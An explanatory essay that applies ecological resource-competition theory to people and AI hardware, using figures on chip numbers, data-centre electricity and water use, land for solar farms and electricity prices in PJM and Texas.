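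Wickman, Diehl and Brännström (2019), in *Evolution of resource specialisation in competitive metacommunities*, asked how many consumers eventually remain as they evolve. In their model, a consumer that is better at taking up one resource is worse at taking up the other. In a uniform habitat, two consumers remained only if the resources were sufficiently substitutable and the trade-off favoured specialists. With essential resources, only one consumer remained.

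That result depends partly on Wickman and colleagues' assumption that a consumer takes more of whichever resource is more available to it, given its uptake ability. Consumers of essential resources then take relatively less of the resource that limits them, as in many of the green-algae pairs. Wickman and colleagues acknowledge that the chemical make-up of an alga's cells may determine its consumption instead, in which case two consumers can coexist. But if both uptake and make-up can evolve, they expect one type to win at each supply point, the type that both resources limit equally.

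Under this theory of convergence, evolution can preserve coexistence on substitutable resources but tends to undermine it on essential ones. Bernhardt and colleagues point out that the theory assumes fixed consumption and a trade-off between resources, neither of which their algae showed. But coexistence could still fail without the trade-off, because one consumer could become better at using both resources.

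### Supply that differs from place to place

A region with varied supply ratios can contain more than two consumers of two resources, as with A, B and E. Tilman later suggested that such variation could maintain an unlimited number of species even as they evolved. Wickman and colleagues note that this is strictly true only if nothing moves between places and each consumer is perfectly adapted to its own place. Movement brings in competitors from elsewhere and evens out the differences between places.

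They therefore simulated evolution in nine landscapes where supply varied smoothly and both consumers and resources spread. The average supply was the same as in their uniform habitat, but most combinations of resource type and trade-off supported more consumers, and in one example seven persisted on two essential resources.

Some conditions that allow coexistence in a uniform habitat gave particularly low diversity here. If resources are perfectly substitutable and the trade-off favours specialists, two extreme specialists evolve. Each reduces its own resource so far across the whole landscape that no other consumer can live there. Extreme specialists can't do this with essential resources, because each needs both.

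Consumers were most common where their preferred resource was plentiful if the resources were substitutable, but where it was scarce if the resources were essential. A wins at (8, 20) for the same reason, because A can tolerate the shortage of resource 1 and B can't.

Variation within a single habitat can also help competitors coexist. *A graphical theory of competition on spatial resource gradients* models an unmixed water column, where the consumption rule is reversed because light comes from above and nutrients from below. Nutrients reach deeper algae first, so algae near the surface can exclude a deeper competitor only by blocking its light. In this model, coexistence was more likely than a priority effect.

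The water column also allows coexistence that we would not predict from R*. Suppose one alga grows and dies twice as fast as another. Doubling both rates leaves its R* unchanged, so this gives it no advantage in a well-mixed tank. In the water column, however, drifting out of the layer where it can grow reduces its net growth proportionally less, so it can coexist with a slower competitor, or even replace it, despite needing more of both resources.

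### Supply that changes over time

A varying supply can favour different consumers at different times. The fast-growing consumer has a maximum growth rate of 2 per day and a k of 12. At 2 units of the resource, A grows by 0.40 per day and the fast grower by 0.29. At 12 units, A grows by 0.80 and the fast grower by 1.00. A steady supply would eventually leave only A. If the resource arrives in large pulses, the fast grower gains after each pulse and A gains as the resource runs low.

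Each consumer may then create conditions that suit the other. When the fast grower is common, it uses up each pulse quickly, leaving a long lean period that favors A. When A is common, the pulse lasts longer, which favors the fast grower. The two can therefore persist on a single resource if the pulses are a suitable size and come at suitable intervals. The loose trade-off between R* and maximum growth rate in *Chlamydomonas* suggests that evolution can produce both kinds of consumer.

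Mancuso, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Environmental fluctuations reshape an unexpected diversity-disturbance relationship in a microbial community*, tested how fluctuations affect soil bacteria from a lawn at Boston University. They grew the bacteria for six days in 64 small automated chemostats. Some received fresh medium almost continuously, and others received the same daily amount in 16, 4 or 1 bursts. Each burst brought in food and washed out bacteria. The communities kept more diversity when the medium came in fewer, larger bursts.

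With near-continuous dilution, they found about half as many species at intermediate flow rates as at low or high ones. Their explanation is that competitors can switch rank as losses rise. At a loss rate of 0.5 per day, A has an R* of 3 and the fast grower has 4. At 0.8 per day, the values are 12 and 8, so the fast grower wins. With two resources, the consumers may switch roles on both as losses rise, and the coexistence region closes near the point where they switch.

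Mancuso and colleagues' simulations with Monod growth reproduced both results. When they made growth increase linearly with the resource, or used Lotka–Volterra equations, the timing of dilution made no difference. The benefit of fluctuations therefore depends on differences in how consumers' growth levels off. The experiment does not show that species outnumbered resources, because the broth contained an unknown number of nutrients. Six days was also too short to be sure that the communities had settled, although their composition was changing much more slowly by the end.

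### How long exclusion takes

The diagram shows where populations end up but not how long they take to get there. That depends largely on how fast a rare newcomer grows at the resource levels an established consumer has left. With one resource, A grows by 0.32 per day at the level B leaves, so it increases a thousandfold in about three weeks. A newcomer whose R* was only 5 percent below A's would grow by less than 0.01 per day when A was established, and would need nearly two years for the same increase.

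Two consumers that will eventually coexist can also pass through a stage that looks like exclusion. Van Opheusden and colleagues simulated such a pair. Both started rare, but one was ten times as numerous as the other. The resources first rose almost to the supply point. The more numerous consumer then grew and nearly stabilized, as if it had no competitor. The other increased only later, but ended up more than twice as common.

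Van Opheusden and colleagues therefore want ecologists to calculate the size of each λ as well as its sign. When exclusion is slow, both consumers persist for a while even though their coexistence isn't stable, and they have time to evolve. At a loss rate of 0.25 per day, two years is roughly 250 generations, not many fewer than *Chlamydomonas* took to cut its phosphorus requirement by up to 85 percent.

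### Consumers that supply each other

So far, each consumer has affected the others only by using up resources, but many microbes also live on substances that others release. In *Dependency–competition tradeoffs structure microbial niches and nitrogen cycling*, Xu, Sun and Zakem (2026) modelled this for oxygen-free ocean water, where microbes convert nitrate to nitrogen gas in steps. They call a population that makes a needed substance a feeder and the one that uses it a recipient.

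A consumer that depends on another's by-product can invade only if the other's population is large enough. Suppose that consumer C, which lives on resource 1 alone, releases half a unit of by-product for each new individual, and that consumer F needs a by-product level of 1 to maintain its population. If the by-product washes out at the same rate as C is lost, a population of N leaves N/2 units in the water, so F can invade only if C's population is above 2. C's population is S1 − 1, where S1 is the supply of resource 1, so S1 must be above 3 for F to invade, even if F doesn't consume resource 1.

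Xu and colleagues began with two feeders that compete for organic matter and nitrate. One turns nitrate into nitrite, and the other turns it into nitrous oxide. The nitrite producer needs slightly less organic matter, the nitrous-oxide producer needs about half as much nitrate, and both persist at intermediate supply ratios. Adding a recipient had a different effect in each case:

| Recipient | What it uses | Effect on its feeder |
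|---|---|---|
| Anammox bacteria | Nitrite and ammonium | None on the competition between the two feeders |
| Nitrite user | Nitrite and organic matter | Helps the nitrite producer against its competitor |
| Nitrous-oxide user | Nitrous oxide and organic matter | Harms the nitrous-oxide producer |

The last two differ because, when the feeders live together, organic matter limits the nitrous-oxide producer and nitrate limits the nitrite producer. A recipient that uses up organic matter therefore harms the nitrous-oxide producer, whichever feeder the recipient depends on.

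The nitrite user can even turn coexistence into a priority effect. Write c1 for the amount of nitrate the nitrite producer takes per unit of organic matter, and c3 for the amount of nitrite its recipient takes per unit. Together they take nitrate and organic matter in this ratio:

joint ratio = c1/(1 + c1/c3)

In the model, c1 is 13.6 and c3 is 8.2, so the joint ratio is 5.1. The nitrous-oxide producer's ratio is 6.4. Alone, the nitrite producer is limited by nitrate and takes relatively more of it than its competitor does, so the consumption condition holds. When its recipient is present, the two together take relatively less nitrate than the competitor, and the condition fails. At some supply points where the two feeders would have coexisted, whichever side establishes itself first now keeps the other out.

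Recipients can also affect one another. If anammox bacteria capture nitrite better than the nitrite user does, they hold its numbers down. This leaves more organic matter for the nitrous-oxide producer and widens the range in which the two feeders coexist. Xu and colleagues think the bacteria probably do capture it better but say the evidence is unsettled. They assume a steady supply and expect a variable one would allow more coexistence.

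A recipient's dependence on its feeder gives the feeder some protection. Suppose each new F individual takes half a unit of resource 1 as well as 1 unit of the by-product, and F's R* for resource 1 is 0.5. With S1 at 12, C's population falls from 11 to 9.2, and F reaches 3.6. F needs less of resource 1 than C does, but it can't exclude C because the by-product would run out. If the environment supplied the by-product up to a level of 30, F would reduce resource 1 to 0.5 and C would die out. Xu and colleagues make the same point about the nitrite user, which could exclude its feeder only if enough nitrite came from somewhere else. AI systems that rely on people for chips and electricity are in a similar position to F, and their dependence would protect people only until the systems had another source.

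## Food and water for people, electricity and chips for AI systems

To draw Tilman's diagram for people and AI systems, we first have to decide what to count. People are easy to count, but "an AI system" could mean a model, one of its running copies, or the hardware underneath. A model is a large file of numbers that is easy to copy. It uses resources only while it runs, and it can run only on a chip. Running hardware is therefore the closest match to a population in this theory, and one individual is a working AI chip plus its share of the surrounding servers and cooling.

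In *Artificially Intelligent Agents in Our Economy*, the economist Anton Korinek (2018) treats both people and machines as absorbing spending that maintains them, improves them or adds to their number. Korinek also notes that absorbing resources does not require consciousness, which answers one objection to calling AI systems consumers. Tilman's theory already applies to algae, which take up phosphate without wanting it.

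### How the AI population grows and shrinks

The AI population grows when a company installs more chips than it retires. The five largest designers of AI chips had shipped about 20 million of them by late 2025, according to *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) by the research institute Epoch AI. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold per year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta pay for much of this growth. Fitzgerald (2026) calculates in *Follow the CAPEX* that their capital spending exceeded $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up 84 percent from a year earlier.

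Chips don't multiply just because electricity is plentiful, as algae do when the resources in the water are above their break-even level. People have to decide to buy more chips, and they do so because they expect the chips to earn money. *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, from the International Energy Agency (IEA), warns that the growth of data centres will be sensitive to market sentiment because technology companies can no longer pay for all of it themselves. If investors lost confidence, the AI population could shrink at resource levels where it now grows, so its isocline depends partly on investors' expectations.

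For now, resources seem to limit how fast the AI population grows. Epoch AI reports that leaders of most major AI companies have said publicly that they want more chips than they can get. A single company can grow faster than the chip supply by taking a larger share of it, as Epoch AI says Anthropic and OpenAI have been doing, but the AI population as a whole can't grow that way.

AI systems lose hardware through wear and retirement. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites hardware failure rates of 2 to 5 percent per month in IBM's AI clusters. Without repairs, that would remove between a fifth and almost half of the hardware in a year. But technicians repair many of these machines, so the failure rate is higher than the rate of permanent loss, which is the closer equivalent of a death rate.

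Estimates of how long chips last vary widely:

- SpaceDaily reports that the investor Michael Burry, among others, thinks two or three years is realistic. Fortune describes Burry's accusation that technology companies inflate their profits by assuming longer lives.
- Sean Goedecke, who has collected evidence for longer lives, notes that Google claims to have eight-year-old chips in full use. The head of Amazon's cloud business said in February 2026 that it had never retired a server with Nvidia's A100 chip, which went on sale in 2020.
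- Epoch AI found that a leading chip design stays in use for training the largest models for a median of 3.9 years after its release. That measures how long a chip stays competitive, and it may do other work for years afterwards.

An average chip life of two years means replacing half the chips each year, and a life of eight years means replacing an eighth. By comparison, fewer than 1 in 100 people die each year. The loss rate for chips is hard to observe while their number is growing this fast. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* does not subtract retired chips from its totals, because the last two years of shipments make up most of the stock. Losses would matter much more if growth stopped. A stock of 20 million chips with an average life of five years would need 4 million replacements a year to stay the same size.

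### Four resources on two axes

The diagram has room for two resources, but people and AI systems have four between them. Each pair is essential, since food can't replace water and chips can't replace electricity. We can therefore use Liebig's law to combine each pair into sets, each containing the two resources in the proportion the consumer needs. For AI hardware:

complete sets = min[chips, electric power/power per chip]

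Suppose companies have 10 million new chips waiting and 20 gigawatts (GW) of unused electrical capacity, and each chip needs 2.5 kilowatts, including cooling and other equipment. The capacity is enough to run 8 million chips, so the other 2 million stay in storage. A chip counts as a resource while it is in storage and as part of the population once somebody switches it on.

The horizontal axis then shows sets of food and water, and the vertical axis shows sets of electricity and chips. The axes don't show which resource in a set is scarcer, and that can matter. For example, if AI systems take water in a region where food limits people, the number of complete sets doesn't change.

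Counting the AI population in chips also hides hardware improvements. Epoch AI reports that Nvidia's B200, released in 2024, does about three times as much computation per watt as the A100. If we measured the population by computation instead, better chips would partly make up for a shortage of electricity, and the corner of the isocline for chips and electricity would be rounded.

### What a person and a chip use

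An adult needs roughly 2,000 to 2,500 kilocalories of food a day, an average of about 100 to 120 watts. The usual United Nations guideline for water is 50 to 100 litres per person per day, which covers drinking, cooking and washing.

An AI chip draws about 1,000 watts at full load, as much as a microwave oven. Chips use about 40 percent of an AI data centre's power, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, so the data centre needs about 2,500 watts for each 1,000-watt chip. A significant share of the rest goes on cooling (Ostrovsky, 2026, *What you need to know about AI energy use*). Liquid flowing through metal plates absorbs heat from the servers and passes it to a stream of water, which releases it outdoors.

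How much water this uses up depends on that last step. Evaporating a litre of water carries away about 0.68 kilowatt-hours of heat. A chip and its equipment produce up to 60 kilowatt-hours of heat a day, so a data centre that relied entirely on evaporation would lose up to about 90 litres per chip per day. One that cooled the water with outside air, as a car radiator does, would lose almost none.

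| | One person | One AI chip, with its share of the data centre |
|---|---|---|
| Power | 100–120 watts, from food | about 2,500 watts, from electricity |
| Water per day | 50–100 litres | 0 to about 90 litres |
| Number | more than 8 billion | about 20 million shipped by late 2025 |
| Losses per year | less than 1% | about 12–50%, depending on chip life |

A chip uses more than 20 times as much power as a person. But there are about 400 people for every chip, so people use far more energy in total as food than AI chips use as electricity. The world's food intake comes to more than 800 GW. Epoch AI estimates that running every AI chip sold by the end of 2025 at full load would take about 30 GW, roughly the peak demand of New York State. That averages less than 2,500 watts per chip because many older chips draw less power.

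The IEA measures the actual electricity consumption of all kinds of data centres. They used 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) in 2025, an average of 55 GW, and the IEA expects them to use 950 TWh in 2030, about 3 percent of world demand. It expects consumption by AI-focused centres to triple over the same period. Our World in Data notes that these centres would then use about as much as all the others combined, which implies that they used roughly 160 TWh in 2025, or 18 GW on average. That is well below Epoch AI's 30 GW, but the two figures are compatible because many of the chips arrived late in the year, some were probably not yet installed, and few run at full load all the time.

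These figures describe how much each individual consumes, which differs from R*. Nobody can yet measure an R* for AI systems, because their population has never stopped growing. Food and water fit the theory awkwardly because, in most countries, more food would not make the population grow faster. People need some minimum level of both, but above it other factors determine how fast the population changes.

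### Whether chips or electricity limits AI in 2026

Electricity limits the AI population if more electricity alone would make it grow faster, and the same goes for chips. In 2026 there is evidence that both are limiting. The IEA's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026) lists six bottlenecks that delay data centres. Four concern electricity (gas turbines, transformers, grid connections and new transmission lines) and two concern chips (memory and advanced packaging).

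The case for electricity as a limiting resource is mainly about delay. Works in Progress' *What's really slowing down the AI buildout* argues that the United States has enough electricity for its data centres but has trouble getting it to them. Some developers avoid the wait for a grid connection by building their own gas power plants. Ostrovsky gives the example of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which got a 140-megawatt data centre running in 122 days. The IEA doubts that this is always faster, because gas turbines are scarce and a reliable on-site supply needs 30 to 70 percent more generating capacity than the data centre uses.

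Cost is a much smaller obstacle. At 15 to 20 cents per kilowatt-hour, 2,500 watts would cost $3,300 to $4,400 a year, whereas Nvidia's H100 chip cost about $34,000 when it came out in 2022. As Ostrovsky argues, a company that can pay for the chips can probably pay for the power, even if electricity were much more expensive.

Money can't relieve the chip shortage as quickly. TSMC makes nearly all leading AI chips, and three other companies make most of the high-bandwidth memory those chips use. Epoch AI considers this memory to have been perhaps the tightest constraint on chip production in late 2025, and the IEA expects the shortage to last until at least the end of 2027. If electricity were the main limit everywhere, companies would have large stocks of idle chips and little reason to complain that they couldn't buy more.

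So chips, and memory in particular, probably limit the AI population as a whole, while electricity limits it at many sites. Extra chips would go to sites that already have power, and extra grid connections would help companies that already have chips. Either would increase the total, as it increased when Held and Manhart's experimenters added nutrients to samples containing many species.

### Separate needs without shared consumption

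The following numbers are illustrative, not estimates. Suppose people need a food-and-water level of 4 to maintain their population, and AI systems need an electricity level of 4, where "electricity" means complete sets of electricity and chips. Both populations are in arbitrary units, and the resources' renewal rate equals both populations' loss rate, as in the example of A and B.

As with consumers C and D, the isoclines are straight lines, vertical at 4 for people and horizontal at 4 for AI systems. If each new individual takes 1 unit of its own resource and none of the other's, both populations reach 8 from a supply point of (12, 12). If the supply of electricity rises to 1,000, the AI population reaches 996 and the human population stays at 8.

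In this case the two do not compete. Either could still die out if its own resource ran short, but the other would not have contributed.

### Separate needs with shared consumption

Now suppose that each new individual also takes half a unit of the other's resource. AI systems might take water for cooling, for example, and people use electricity at home and at work. The isoclines stay where they are, but each consumer now reduces the resource that limits the other. Writing NP for people and NAI for AI systems, the balance equations at the crossing point, (4, 4), are:

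S1 − 4 = NP + 0.5·NAI

S2 − 4 = 0.5·NP + NAI

Solving them gives:

NP = [2·(S1 − 4) − (S2 − 4)]/1.5

NAI = [2·(S2 − 4) − (S1 − 4)]/1.5

Both populations are positive only if the supply ratio, (S2 − 4)/(S1 − 4), is between 1/2 and 2. Each consumer takes relatively more of the resource that limits it, so the steady state is stable. When S1 and S2 are both 12, the ratio is 1 and both populations persist at 5.33.

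From (8, 16) the ratio is 3, and AI systems exclude people. An AI population on its own grows to 12, which reduces electricity to 4. It also uses 6 units of food and water and leaves 2, half of what people need, so people die out. This happens even if people were there first, because on their own they reach a population of 4 and leave electricity at 14, where AI systems can grow. From (16, 8), by the same reasoning, people exclude AI systems.

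| Supply of food and water, electricity | People and AI systems, no shared consumption | People and AI systems, shared consumption | Food and water left, shared consumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| (12, 12) | 8 and 8 | 5.33 and 5.33 | 4 |
| (12, 16) | 8 and 12 | 2.67 and 10.67 | 4 |
| (12, 24) | 8 and 20 | 0 and 20 | 2 |
| (8, 16) | 4 and 12 | 0 and 12 | 2 |

In the first three rows, the supply of electricity rises while the supply of food and water stays the same. With shared consumption, the human population falls from 5.33 to zero because the extra electricity supports more AI systems, which take more food and water. In this model, a society that expanded its electricity supply for AI could therefore harm itself without losing any farms or reservoirs.

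How much AI systems must take to exclude people depends on how many of them there are. Let x be the amount of food and water that goes into each new AI system. An established AI population numbers S2 − 4 and leaves S1 − x·(S2 − 4) of food and water, so it excludes people if:

x > (S1 − 4)/(S2 − 4)

At the supply point (8, 16), the threshold is one third. If the supply of electricity were 404 instead of 16, the threshold would be one hundredth. A very small overlap is therefore harmless only while the AI population is limited. The condition does not depend on how much electricity people take, so people would not protect themselves from exclusion by using more electricity.

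People now decide how many chips to make and install, which the model leaves out. At (8, 16), the AI population replaces its losses even after people have died out, which today's hardware could not do. If production stopped and the average chip lasted five years, nearly seven-eighths of the population would be gone within ten years, even if the electricity stayed on. The exclusion in this example therefore requires AI systems that can get chips and electricity without people.

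The value of 0.5 is invented, but the figures for water give some idea of the present overlap. Cooling one chip entirely by evaporation could use about as much water in a day as one person needs for drinking, cooking and washing, so the overlap per individual could be large. The total overlap is small, because removing all the heat from 30 GW of AI hardware by evaporation would use about 1 billion litres a day, while eight billion people at 50 litres each need 400 billion. AI systems would therefore use about 0.25 percent as much water as people, though a large data centre can still strain a local supply. People take much more of the electricity. The IEA's *Energy demand from AI* estimates that all data centres together used about 1.5 percent of the world's electricity in 2024, which left 98.5 percent for everything else. The water figures cover only what people use directly and what evaporates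 at the data centre. They leave out the water used by power stations, chip factories and farms, and farms use far more water to grow a person's food than that person drinks.

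## The land, water and energy behind both sets of resources

The supply of food and water and the supply of electricity and chips depend partly on the same inputs, although the diagram for people and AI systems treats the two supplies as independent. A field can grow wheat or hold solar panels, and natural gas can go to a fertiliser factory or a power station. AI systems can therefore reduce the food supply by using a shared input, even if they take no food.

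### What food and electricity come from

Crops need land, sunlight, water and nutrients, and most farm machinery burns diesel. Nearly all nitrogen fertiliser starts as ammonia, and ammonia factories usually get their hydrogen from natural gas or coal. Solar farms need land and sunlight, while gas, coal and nuclear power stations need fuel and usually cooling water. Chip factories use silicon, copper and small amounts of rarer minerals, along with a lot of electricity and very pure water.

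| Input | Use for food and water | Use for electricity and chips | Possible replacements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land | Crops and pasture | Solar farms, mines, data centres | Deserts and roofs for solar panels |
| Sunlight | Plant growth | Solar power | Lamps for crops; wind or fuel for electricity |
| Fresh water | Irrigation, drinking, washing | Cooling, chip factories | Desalinated sea water; air cooling for data centres |
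| Natural gas | Nitrogen fertiliser | Gas power stations | Hydrogen from water for fertiliser; other power stations |
| Minerals | Phosphate and potash for fertiliser | Silicon, copper and others | Few, but the two needs hardly overlap |

Desalinated sea water is cheap enough for cooling chips and for drinking, but far too expensive for growing wheat. Desalinating 1,000 litres takes about 3.5 kilowatt-hours of electricity and typically costs between 50 cents and a dollar. If cooling a chip evaporates 90 litres a day, desalinating that much water would add about 0.3 kilowatt-hours to the 60 the chip already uses. A kilogram of wheat takes roughly 1,000 litres to grow and usually sells for 20 to 30 cents, so a farmer who irrigated it with desalinated water would lose money.

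Fertiliser factories can get hydrogen by splitting water with electricity, but the resulting ammonia has usually cost at least twice as much as ammonia made from natural gas. Each tonne takes about 10 megawatt-hours of electricity. Fertiliser uses around 130 million tonnes of ammonia a year, and making all of it this way would take 1,300 terawatt-hours, more than two and a half times what all data centres used in 2025. Food production would then depend less on gas and more on electricity, which AI systems also need.

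Sunlight is the hardest input to replace in growing food. If an indoor farm turned 2 percent of its electricity into edible energy, a good result for grain, a person's diet of 110 watts would take 5,500 watts of electricity. That is more than twice what an AI chip uses, including its share of the data centre.

Electricity can come from many sources, including offshore wind farms, nuclear plants and solar panels in the desert, while food can come from far fewer. AI companies therefore need farmland less than farmers do, but if they took it anyway, people would have trouble growing their food elsewhere.

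### A shared input of 24 units

The following numbers are an illustration and do not come from a published model. Suppose a society has 24 units of one input, such as land, and each unit can produce either one unit of food and water or one unit of electricity and chips. The supply levels then always add up to the same total:

S1 + S2 = 24

The supply point can only move along this line. As in the earlier case without shared consumption, each population needs its own resource at a level of 4 and grows to its supply minus 4.

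| Supply of food and water, electricity | People | AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| (21, 3) | 17 | 0 |
| (12, 12) | 8 | 8 |
| (5, 19) | 1 | 15 |
| (3, 21) | 0 | 17 |

At (3, 21), people die out although AI systems take none of their food. Whenever both populations persist, their numbers add up to 16, so each additional AI system means one fewer person. An ecologist who measured only what each population needs and takes would wrongly conclude that the two do not compete.

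Now suppose that each unit of input yields y1 units of food and water or y2 units of electricity. The line becomes:

S1/y1 + S2/y2 = 24

People survive if they keep more than 4/y1 units of the input. Doubling crop yields would halve this minimum from 4 to 2, so people could live on the 3 units that were previously too few. Better solar panels raise y2, which doesn't affect the minimum. Better panels might leave more land for crops, because AI systems would need less of it, or make land more valuable for panels. The theory cannot predict which would happen, because it takes the supply point as given.

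When two populations directly consume each other's resources, they can coexist over a narrower range of supplies. If each new individual also takes half a unit of the other population's resource, both populations persist only when the food supply is between 9.33 and 14.67, instead of between 4 and 20.

The total could grow beyond 24. If AI systems helped raise it to 40 by improving crops or making barren land usable, they could use 28 units and still leave people 12. Sharing an input endangers people only if AI systems' use of it grows faster than the total, or if people lose some of what they already had.

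### A hectare of wheat and a hectare of solar panels

An average hectare of wheat yields about 3.5 tonnes a year, or 12 million kilocalories. That is enough to feed about 14 people, before losses in storage and milling. Few people live on wheat alone, and the world has about one hectare of cropland for every five people, plus a larger area of pasture.

A hectare of solar farm in a reasonably sunny place produces about 1,000 MWh a year, an average of 114 kilowatts. That would run about 45 AI chips drawing 2,500 watts each, if batteries or other power stations covered the nights. A hectare of wheat yields only about 14 MWh of food energy a year, so the panels capture roughly 70 times as much usable energy from the same area of land.

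With 24 hectares, the line from the illustration becomes:

people/14 + chips/45 = 24

Dividing the land equally between wheat and panels would support 168 people and 540 chips, so roughly three chips take up as much land as it takes to feed one person. With 3 hectares of wheat and 21 of panels, the land would support 42 people and 945 chips. A village of 56 people needs 4 hectares of wheat, so this split would leave 14 of them without food.

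The world has about 1.6 billion hectares of cropland, and AI needs very little of it so far. Solar farms that supplied the 30 GW needed to run every AI chip sold by the end of 2025 would cover about 260,000 hectares, or 0.02 percent of that area. Supplying the 950 TWh that the IEA expects all data centres to use in 2030 would take 0.06 percent. The actual loss of farmland is smaller, because many data centres run on gas or nuclear power and many solar farms stand on land that is unsuitable for farming.

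The share is larger in the United States, but still small. *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?* (Watten, Bistline and Blanford, 2026) cites projections that data centres, which used about 4.5 percent of the country's electricity in 2024, may use 9 to 17 percent by 2030. At 17 percent, they would need about 700,000 hectares of solar panels. American farmers grow corn for ethanol on roughly 12 million hectares, so car fuel takes far more land from food than data centres would.

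A single project can still change the land around it. A data centre using 1 GW around the clock would need nearly 9,000 hectares of solar panels, about 6 percent of a typical county in Iowa. Solar developers also tend to want flat, open land near power lines, which is often good farmland.

The IEA expects electricity use at AI-focused data centres to triple between 2025 and 2030. If AI's electricity use kept tripling every five years, the solar farms to power it would need an area equal to all the world's cropland after about 40 years. Growth could slow long before then, but the overlap could still rise above today's small percentages.

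### Water in dry regions

Farms worldwide withdraw about 7.7 trillion litres of fresh water a day, roughly 7,700 times as much as all AI hardware would use if its cooling relied entirely on evaporation. Cooling AI hardware therefore takes far too little water to reduce the world's food supply.

Water is expensive to move, however, so local supplies matter more than the world total. A 100-megawatt data centre cooled entirely by evaporation would lose about 3.5 million litres a day. That is about as much as 12,000 people use at home at a typical American rate of 300 litres each, or as much as farmers in the Arizona desert put on 70 hectares of alfalfa. Such a data centre could strain a small town's water system while making little difference to farming in the same river basin. In The Dalles, a small city in a dry part of Oregon, Google's data centres used more than a quarter of the city's water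 in 2021.

The larger and older conflict over the Colorado River shows how people can lose water to a richer user. Noahpinion's *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* points out that agribusiness uses most of the river's water, which sometimes leaves nearby households short. Much of that water still produces food, but the buyers may live far away. Data centres could have a similar effect in a dry town if they had first claim on its water.

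Operators can avoid most of this water use by cooling with outside air, but fans and chillers usually use more electricity in hot weather. In a desert, saving water can therefore add to demand on the grid when households are running their air conditioners.

### Household electricity prices

People and data centres use the same electricity grids, so this overlap is easier to measure. Evidence up to 2024 suggests that data centres made electricity slightly cheaper for American households. Watten and colleagues estimate that each 10 percent increase in a state's data-centre capacity lowered household prices by about 0.4 percent, and that growth between 2019 and 2024 lowered them by about 6 percent in total.

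Household electricity prices mostly reflect average costs. Customers have to pay for the grid's power stations and cables however much electricity they use. If the grid has spare capacity, a large new customer takes on part of those fixed costs and everyone else's share falls. In resource-ratio terms, data centres would then be helping to supply people with electricity instead of competing with them for it.

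Comparing states directly could be misleading, because companies may build data centres where they expect electricity to stay cheap. Watten and colleagues therefore predicted each state's data-centre growth from the length of interstate highway planned for it in 1947. The fibre-optic cables that data centres need often follow highways, but an 80-year-old road plan should have little effect on recent electricity prices. They adjusted for population and economic output, which highways also affect. The prediction is fairly weak, but they used a statistical test designed for that problem. They warn that shortages of turbines and transformers could reverse the result. Two of the three researchers work at EPRI, an institute that utilities largely fund.

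That may already have happened in the region served by PJM, which runs the grid for about 67 million people in the eastern United States. PJM holds auctions in which power stations promise to be available in a future year. The price of this capacity was $28.92 per megawatt per day for the year beginning in June 2024 and $269.92 for the next. It has since stayed above $320, even with a cap.

Lahvis, Kogishi and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of PJM’s Capacity Market*, a report for New Jersey's utility regulator, compare three auctions with estimates of how they would have gone without large new users, mainly data centres:

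| Year of delivery | Increase in payments due to large new users | Increase in capacity bought |
|---|---|---|
| 2025–26 | 174.3% | 1.7% |
| 2026–27 | 82.1% | 0.7% |
| 2027–28 | 65.5% | 1.0% |

The extra demand raised payments sharply but added little capacity. Without the cap, payments in the last auction would have risen by 283 percent and capacity by 4.9 percent. Lahvis and colleagues blame slow permits, scarce equipment and uncertainty about future demand, which makes investors reluctant to build. Unlike the total in the illustration, which stayed at 24 units, PJM's capacity could grow, but so far it has grown much more slowly than demand.

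PJM's independent market monitor attributes $29.4 billion of the charges in the last four auctions to data centres, or 46 percent of the total, BTW Media reports. That is about $110 per resident of the region per year, though businesses and the data centres themselves pay part of it. Many of these data centres do not exist yet. Unbuilt ones accounted for about $6.2 billion of the $6.5 billion attributed to data centres in the December 2025 auction, according to Utility Dive. Companies can therefore raise the price of electricity just by announcing plans, unlike algae, which cannot make phosphate scarce before they arrive.

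Capacity is only one part of an electricity bill. Data centres accounted for 9 percent of PJM's total wholesale costs in the first part of 2026, according to Howland's *Data center load made up 9% of PJM wholesale costs* (2026). In *Data centers and your electric bills*, written for an Illinois consumer group, Sherman (2026) puts capacity at roughly 20 percent of the supply part of the bill. Customers of the state's two main utilities were paying supply prices 29 to 50 percent higher than two years earlier, which Sherman attributes largely to the auctions. In New Jersey, average bills rose by 17 to 20 percent in 2025, though Lahvis and colleagues attribute only part of that to capacity prices.

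Studies that look for an effect near individual data centres find much less. The New Jersey State Policy Lab (2026) found no statistically significant change in household bills across whole utilities, the level at which regulators set rates. It estimated an increase of 35 cents a month, or a fall of $2 when utilities with more households were given more weight. The National Center for Energy Analytics' *Don’t Blame the Data Centers* cites a University of Southern California study which found that congestion added $2.30 per MWh to local wholesale prices in the year after the first data centre opened at a point on the grid. That is 0.23 cents per kilowatt-hour, little more than 1 percent of what American households typically pay.

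These local studies are compatible with the auction figures because an auction spreads its costs over several states. A town with no data centre pays too, so comparing it with a town that has one would not reveal the cost. Sherman makes the same point to residents who hope to protect their bills by keeping data centres out of their neighbourhood.

The national evidence is also compatible with the auction results, because Watten and colleagues' data end in 2024, before the higher capacity prices took effect. Rhodium Group's *Caught in the Current* (2026) also finds that growing demand has coincided with lower prices nationally, but proposed data centres have already raised prices in PJM's region. More demand seems to lower prices while a grid has spare capacity and raise them once that capacity runs out.

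Data centres may raise household electricity costs in Texas next. Zhou, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Data-center growth impacts household electricity costs more through wholesale prices*, modelled what would happen if companies built all 371 data centres they had announced there for 2030, with a total demand of 38.9 GW. Household costs from May to October would rise by 1.64 cents per kilowatt-hour, roughly a tenth of what Texans have recently paid. About two thirds of the increase would come from higher wholesale prices and the rest from new transmission lines. With weather from other years, the increase ranged from 1.28 to 2.26 cents.

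Cutting data-centre demand to a quarter of what has been announced would reduce the wholesale part of the increase only from 1.12 to 0.67 cents. Building gas power stations beside the data centres would help more, cutting the total increase from 1.64 to 0.92 cents. Whether the grid could meet the demand depends heavily on location. If nobody built new infrastructure, adding 5 GW near Houston would leave about 35 gigawatt-hours of demand unmet in a season, while adding it at Childress, in the Texas Panhandle, would leave 18,700.

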